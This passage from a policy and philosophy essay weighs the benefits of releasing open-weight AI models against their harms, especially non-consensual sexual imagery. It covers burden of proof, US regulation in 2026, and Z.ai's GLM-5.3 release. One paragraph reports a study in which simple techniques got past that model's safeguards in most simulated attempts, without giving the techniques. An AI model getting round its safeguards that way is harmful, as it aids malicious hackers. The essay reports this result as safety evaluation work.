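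In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related example to argue against incomparability itself. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable. In one lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the other, the coin flip makes both people slightly better-off artists or both bankers. The second lottery is better for each person, because the odds are the same but the artist's life is better. But no outcome of the second lottery seems better than any outcome of the first, because in every comparison someone swaps one kind of life for the other.

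Someone who believes in incomparability must give up one of two attractive principles. The first is that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. The second is that a lottery cannot be better unless at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the alternative. Tarsney and colleagues think it most natural to give up the second principle.

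Francis and Gustafsson reject it, and their example makes rejecting it easier to accept. Someone can choose a job with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss gives $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the certain offer is better in both respects for someone who values every extra dollar the same and every extra day the same. That person may still be unable to rank the certain offer above either package the coin toss could give.

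A developer who cannot rank the final results should still look at how each option changes the chances of serving each value. A safeguard that slightly reduces abuse without making anyone worse off is worth adding, even though releasing the model with it may still not rank above not releasing the model.

### When a series of choices ends badly

A company can make only permissible choices and still reach an outcome it should have avoided. This happens most easily when it compares each new model only with not releasing it, rather than also with the company's earlier models. Suppose three successive image generators each save users $500 million a year and lead to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 victims respectively. None of them can be ranked against not releasing it, but the third is plainly worse than the first. The company can avoid this decline by asking whether it could release something better,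 including a model prepared as carefully as its last one.

A subtler danger remains even if the company compares each model with the one before it:

| Model | Users' savings per year | Victims per year |
|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million | 2,000 |
| Second, with a weaker filter | $800 million | 4,000 |
| Third, with costly restrictions | $400 million | 3,000 |

Moving from the first model to the second saves users another $300 million but harms 2,000 more women, or $150,000 per woman. Moving from the second to the third gives up $400 million in savings but protects 1,000 women, or $400,000 per woman. Both rates are within the reasonable range, so each move is permissible. But together, they lead to a model that saves users less than the first and harms more women.

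Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with careers. Someone gives up music for a legal career that is neither better nor worse, then gives up law for a slightly worse musical career, and finally pays to return to her original one. Each step seems justified, but she ends up where she started with less money.

Broome replies that someone who chose law over music cannot treat later choices as if that one had never happened. In choosing law, she also chose it over any worse musical career. She may change her mind later, but then she has to repudiate her earlier decision. Her position would be puzzling only if she endorsed both decisions at once. Broome doesn't think it is always irrational to end up worse off than one could have been.

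The company's first decision makes sense only if protecting a woman is worth at most $150,000, and its second only if it is worth at least $400,000. If the managers had written down the rate behind their first decision, they would have noticed the conflict. They could then have kept the second model or admitted that releasing it was a mistake. Admitting this would do little for women whose images were already circulating, and the company could not recall the second model's weights. Changing one's mind therefore has worse consequences in this case than in Broome's.

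His reply also concerns a single person's choices. If a different company had released each of the three models, none would have contradicted itself or had anything to repudiate, but the result for women and users would be the same.

### Options between release and refusal

If the company has considered only release and refusal, it may be able to avoid the conflict by finding a third option, such as a restricted version or a staged release like that of GLM-5.3.

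Intermediate options do not always help. Suppose a restricted version of the image generator would save users $300 million a year and lead to 600 victims. Compared with full release, it would save users $200 million less but protect 1,400 women, or about $143,000 per woman protected. Compared with refusal, it would save users $300 million more but lead to 600 more victims, or $500,000 per victim. Both figures are within the reasonable range, so the company now has three unranked options instead of two.

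The restricted version does beat tossing a coin between release and refusal, which would on average save $250 million and leave 1,000 victims. As with the job offer, an option can be better than a gamble between two others without being better than either of them. But a company that simply chooses release or refusal is not gambling, so the comparison with a coin toss gives it no reason to prefer the restricted version.

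Suppose better engineering produces a version that saves users $450 million and leads to only 100 victims. Compared with full release, it protects 1,900 women at about $26,000 each, which is below the range. Compared with refusal, it saves users $4.5 million for each victim, which is above the range. This version is therefore the best of the three at every reasonable rate. It resolves the conflict because the remaining difference on each side is small, so Boot's condition that both differences be significant no longer holds.

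The value of an intermediate option depends on how it works, not on its position between two extremes. Limiting downloads to approved users sounds moderate, but it may offer little protection if one user leaks the file. A company can also make almost any release look like a compromise by first proposing something worse. If it says it considered publishing an unfiltered model, the filtered one will seem cautious, even though withholding the model is as good an option as it was before.

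### Waiting

A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release. It therefore has a reason to wait if it expects to learn something that could change its decision.

Suppose the managers don't know whether their filter works. Abusers will make sexual images of 200 women a year if it works and of 6,000 if it doesn't. Both are equally likely, and a six-month test would show which is true. People will stop using the model five years from now, and until then it will save them $500 million for each year it is available.

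| Choice | Expected savings | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2.5 billion | 15,500 |
| Refuse for good | None | None |
| Test first, and release only if the filter works | $1.125 billion | 450 |

Releasing now saves about $161,000 per victim compared with refusing for good. That is within the range, so the company cannot rank those two options. But it can be sure that it should test first, because testing first is better than both. It saves $2.5 million per victim compared with refusal, which is above the range. Compared with releasing now, it gives up $1.375 billion and protects 15,050 women, or about $91,000 each, which is below the range.

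This result depends on the length of the test. If it took two years, the company would give up about $115,000 for each woman protected, and waiting would no longer be better at every reasonable rate. Waiting would also protect fewer women if a rival published a similar model in the meantime.

Waiting is much less useful when the uncertainty is about values. If the managers already know that the image generator will lead to 2,000 victims a year, they will face the same choice after a six-month delay. The delay would also cost users $250 million and protect 1,000 women, which is itself a trade-off within the disputed range. Waiting might still be worthwhile if people were likely to agree on a narrower range of weights. They would only need to agree on whether protecting one woman is worth more than $250,000, which would favor refusal, or less, which would favor release.

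*Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of past catastrophes as evidence of safety. A company that delays a release should therefore learn from tests on the unreleased model, and decide in advance how long to wait and what result would lead it to release the model. Otherwise the delay could become permanent without anyone having judged that it should.

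## Who decides, and where the burden of proof lies

Two countries could have different laws on open image generators. In the first, a company may publish its model unless a regulator shows that withholding it would be better. In the second, the company must show that publishing it would be better. Suppose a company in each country has the image generator described earlier, with savings of $500 million a year, 2,000 victims and a reasonable range of $100,000 to $1 million per woman, so release and refusal are unranked. Neither the regulator in the first country nor the company in the second can prove its case, so the same evidence leads to release in the first country and refusal in the second because their defaults differ.

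Without such a law, the result depends on who decides. A developer that values protecting each woman at $150,000 will release the model and one that values it at $400,000 will not, though neither choice is worse than the other.

With open models, the most permissive developer has the most influence, because one release gives everyone the model. Suppose ten companies can each build a similar generator, and each has a 20% chance of placing a low enough value on the harms to justify release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will release its model is 89%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this pattern the "unilateralist's curse". They were mainly concerned with people who misjudge the value of an action, but the same thing happens when people agree on the facts and weigh them differently.

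### What a burden of proof can settle

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The law required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, the government's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. While she waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. American law put the burden of proof for asbestos on the government. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989 after ten years of work. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate.

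Research could answer Kelsey's question, but it can't show how much money would justify a sexual image of a woman who never agreed to it. If a law requires one side to prove that its option is better overall, that side will lose whenever the options can't be ranked, however good its evidence. A burden of proof works better when it concerns a particular fact, such as how many people a filter would protect. The developer should usually bear that burden, since it has the model first and can test it.

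Someone must still decide how much proof is enough, and that decision depends on the disputed value of the harm. In the earlier case of the untested filter, there are 200 victims a year if it works and 6,000 if it fails, with savings of $500 million either way. If the harm to each woman is valued at $100,000, release has a net benefit of $480 million if the filter works and a net loss of $100 million if it fails, so the company should withhold the model only if the chance of failure is above 83%. At $1 million per woman, the net benefit is $300 million and the net loss is $5.5 billion, so a chance of failure just above 5% is enough to withhold it. Anyone who sets the standard of proof between these two percentages has in effect valued the harm at between $100,000 and $1 million per woman.

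### The American default

In 2024 the NTIA concluded in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that open models were changing too quickly for anyone to tell whether their marginal risks exceeded their marginal benefits. The agency asked how to weigh effects on security and safety research against non-consensual intimate imagery and images of child abuse, but did not answer.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring, advising the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

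The NTIA had already found that open models increased the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but openness continued because it was the existing policy and nobody could show that the harms outweighed the benefits. If developers had already needed a licence, the same uncertainty would have been a reason to keep licensing. The NTIA's choice left speech and research alone while the evidence was weak, but restricting models later does not help with those already in circulation.

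The recommendation concerned "dual-use foundation models", which a presidential order had defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters, so it also had little to do with the models that abusers were using. The first Stable Diffusion, for example, had about one billion.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them. In 2026 his administration took more control, mainly over closed models. In June it imposed an export-control order on Anthropic's models, which The Next Web describes as the first such measure aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. An executive order that month let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). By July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the newest frontier models, a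 choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases.

In August the White House told AI companies that reviews of frontier models would be voluntary and that open models would be exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026) adds in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption covers American open models and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. Xinhua reported that open models that made a leap in capability might face review later.

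The government examines some closed models before release but exempts American open models, even though only closed models can be withdrawn afterward. This makes some sense if open models stay several months behind, because reviewing the best closed models shows what open ones will soon be able to do. But that warning only gives people time to prepare and does not let the government stop an open release.

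The US government has assessed Chinese open models after their release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. The administration has also considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

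### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

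This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. It suits harms that happen often enough to be counted. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) already meets it, but the letter does not mention sexual images. One of the first signatories was Black Forest Labs, which released its Flux model before a jump in add-ons depicting real people. The standard works badly for epidemics, because the first clear evidence of the risk could be an outbreak.

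Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed mandatory testing of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend). He doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, he wrote, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

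Amodei wanted tests, rather than assumptions, to settle whether open models are more dangerous. This is a good way to assign the burden of proof for factual questions, since developers would have to produce evidence before release. But he did not specify what result should stop a release or who should decide. Even if a test showed that a model helps attackers a little, people would still disagree about how much help is acceptable in return for cheaper software and better research. His list of risks also leaves out sexual images.

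Each side has money at stake. Nvidia sells processors that run open models, and Hugging Face's business is sharing those models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy of the letter, also lists Amazon among more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that this left Anthropic alone defending a business model it shares with Google and OpenAI. Amodei acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his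 goal.

The letter does not oblige Google or OpenAI to publish anything, which makes their signatures less persuasive than they might seem from companies whose products compete with open models. The Next Web found a tension in Anthropic's position. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other models already had the same capability, which is close to an argument for not restricting open models.

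How a company weighs harms and benefits is likely to favour its own products, so there is good reason for someone else to decide how to weigh them. The companies' arguments may still be right, including Nvidia's about defenders and Anthropic's about viruses.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Three weeks after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai had to decide what to do with a model unusually good at hacking. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that this ability had "developed faster than we expected". The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In a statement quoted on traeai, the company said the model could help defenders fix weaknesses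 sooner but also created "clear dual-use risks".

The journalists Baptista and Chen quoted an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay an open release. They also reported that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Z.ai can enforce that limit on its own service, but not on downloaded copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restraint with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

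Z.ai accepted some burden of proof by testing the model before publishing it. But it announced an approximate release date before the tests were finished, which suggests the tests were meant to improve the release and were unlikely to prevent it.

Anthropic also tested the model. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could also benefit.

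Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent tests would be more convincing. The comparison also shows less about open release than it seems to, because a skilled user could remove even much stronger safeguards from downloaded weights. Better safeguards would mainly have stopped casual misuse and protected Z.ai's hosted service.

The difference in timing may matter more. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues describe this restricted access as a head start before attackers had similar models. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's partners had only two weeks with GLM-5.3 before its release. A longer delay would have given those partners more time to fix flaws, but it would also have kept the model from everyone else who wanted to use it to defend their systems.

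### Zones, red lines and dignity

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, published general advice on such decisions. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after hostile retraining | Publish the weights with basic precautions |
| Yellow | Tolerable with safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
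| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend release and reassess |

A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line" set out in a companion document. The red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. To judge how close a model is to a red line, developers consider where people might use it, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get from it after retraining, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because most controls no longer apply once the weights are published. A developer that wants to publish therefore has more to prove about these dangers.

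The framework barely addresses dignitary harm. Tse and colleagues mention deepfakes once, in a passage about how hard it is to tell fake content from authentic content, and never mention sexual images. A model that could easily make such images, but contained no dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, would cross none of the red lines.

They could reply that their framework covers only frontier general-purpose models, and that most image generators need separate rules. This is a fair answer for a small image generator, but some general-purpose models also make images. The developer of such a model could follow every step of the framework and reasonably believe it had assessed the whole risk.

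Tse and colleagues let each developer make the final weighing according to its tolerance for risk. But a developer that accepts a risk of non-consensual intimate imagery or an epidemic exposes other people to it, not just itself. If every developer follows this advice, the most risk-tolerant one with a capable model sets the risk for everyone. Z.ai also helped write this advice, which it would use to judge its own releases.

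### Who should do the weighing

Other decision-makers have different strengths and weaknesses:

| Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test the model before anyone else | Gains from its own decision and bears little of the harm |
| Regulator | Can compare developers and track the total risk | Has no special knowledge of how much dignity matters |
| Court | Must hear both sides and give reasons | Often acts only after the harm |
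| Legislature | Voters can remove its members | A majority may neglect the people most at risk |
| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary people hear evidence at length | Organisers choose the question, and nobody elected the members |
| People at risk | Know what they stand to lose | Nobody can identify most future victims |

Expertise in testing models does not give anyone the authority to decide how harms should be weighed against benefits. A regulator can estimate how many victims a release will lead to, but its staff know no better than other citizens how much financial benefit would justify that number. A legislature has a better claim to set the range of acceptable trade-offs between harms and benefits, because the public can hold its members responsible.

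Voting, however, counts each person equally, regardless of how much they have at stake. If ten million people would each save $50, 5,000 women would become victims, and everyone voted in their own interest, the savers would win overwhelmingly. Limits based on rights therefore have to apply before anyone votes. Courts can enforce these limits, and a person who has been harmed can bring a case even if most voters do not care about it.

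In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. These protections might resemble those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the US Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected speech, and that a court must be able to review the censor's decision quickly. A similar rule for weights would move the burden back to the government, so a legislature might be unable to require developers to prove their models safe.

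A citizens' assembly can help when a legislature avoids a divisive question. In 2016 Ireland brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider abortion, among other subjects. After hearing from experts and campaigners, most of them recommended a much more liberal law. In 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved a constitutional change that allowed one. An assembly on open image generators could hear from victims, artists and small businesses, then suggest a range for how much weight the legislature should give each harm and benefit.

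Women and girls face most of the risk from such generators, so they need more than a few seats in an assembly. They could have a right to see the evidence before release and to demand an answer to their objections. A veto would give them more power, but it would amount to a permanent default against release. The people at risk may also live outside the country that decides, where its legislature does not represent them, since anyone abroad can download a model published in China or the United States. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

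### Can a fair procedure justify the choice?

Health insurers also have to make decisions that no formula can settle. They cannot pay for every treatment, and the philosopher Norman Daniels argued that no agreed principle determines when small benefits to many patients should outweigh large benefits to a few. He and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed in the 1990s that such decisions could still be legitimate if they met four conditions, which they called accountability for reasonableness:

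1. **Publicity:** the decision and the reasons for it are public.
2. **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, even if they weigh them differently.
3. **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
4. **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

The first condition would require a developer to publish the expected number of victims along with the savings for small clinics. The second would let it cite those savings as a reason, but not its wish to embarrass a rival. The White House reviews would fail the first condition if the rules stayed secret, and they would have difficulty meeting the fourth because they are voluntary.

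The third condition is the hardest for open models to meet. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment can start paying for it after an appeal, though this may come too late for some patients. A developer cannot take back published weights, so to allow for appeals it must publish its evidence and wait for objections before the release. Z.ai's two weeks with selected partners gave outsiders little chance to object.

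Even a procedure that met all four conditions would not show that release was better than refusal. The philosopher John Rawls contrasted criminal trials with fair bets. The correct verdict in a trial depends on whether the defendant is guilty, so even a fair trial can convict an innocent person. A fair bet has no correct result apart from the one it produces, so the winner is entitled to the money. Choosing between unranked options resembles the bet in that there is no correct ranking to miss. But under a fair procedure, a panel can still get the facts wrong, overlook a better option or approve something that violates rights, and the fairness of the procedure does not excuse those mistakes.

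The philosopher David Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as a vote. But unlike a coin toss, a hearing can give a victim the chance to point out that the developer never tested its filter, and give people a reason to look for a safer version. If two unranked options remain after a thorough hearing, a coin toss would be less objectionable, though a vote would at least let people take part in a decision that affects them.

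A woman whose abuser used the released model against her may still ask why anyone was entitled to expose her to this. Nobody could establish that the savings were worth more than her loss, so that is a bad answer. It is better to be able to tell her that the developer removed every risk it reasonably could, that people like her saw the evidence and could object, and that a body with no financial interest made the decision for public reasons. She can accept that this body had the authority to decide without agreeing with its decision.

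Every decision procedure needs a default. Suppose a board votes five to four to release a model. The model is released if a simple majority is enough, but not if release requires six votes. Whoever writes the voting rule therefore assigns the burden of proof, and needs reasons for where they place it. Releasing an open image generator is irreversible, and most of the people it puts at risk gain nothing from it, so it makes sense to require more than a bare majority for release. But if careful tests have found a text model no more dangerous than existing ones, a ban would restrict many people's freedom to prevent a harm that nobody has shown to be likely. Supporters of that ban should need more than a bare majority to impose it.
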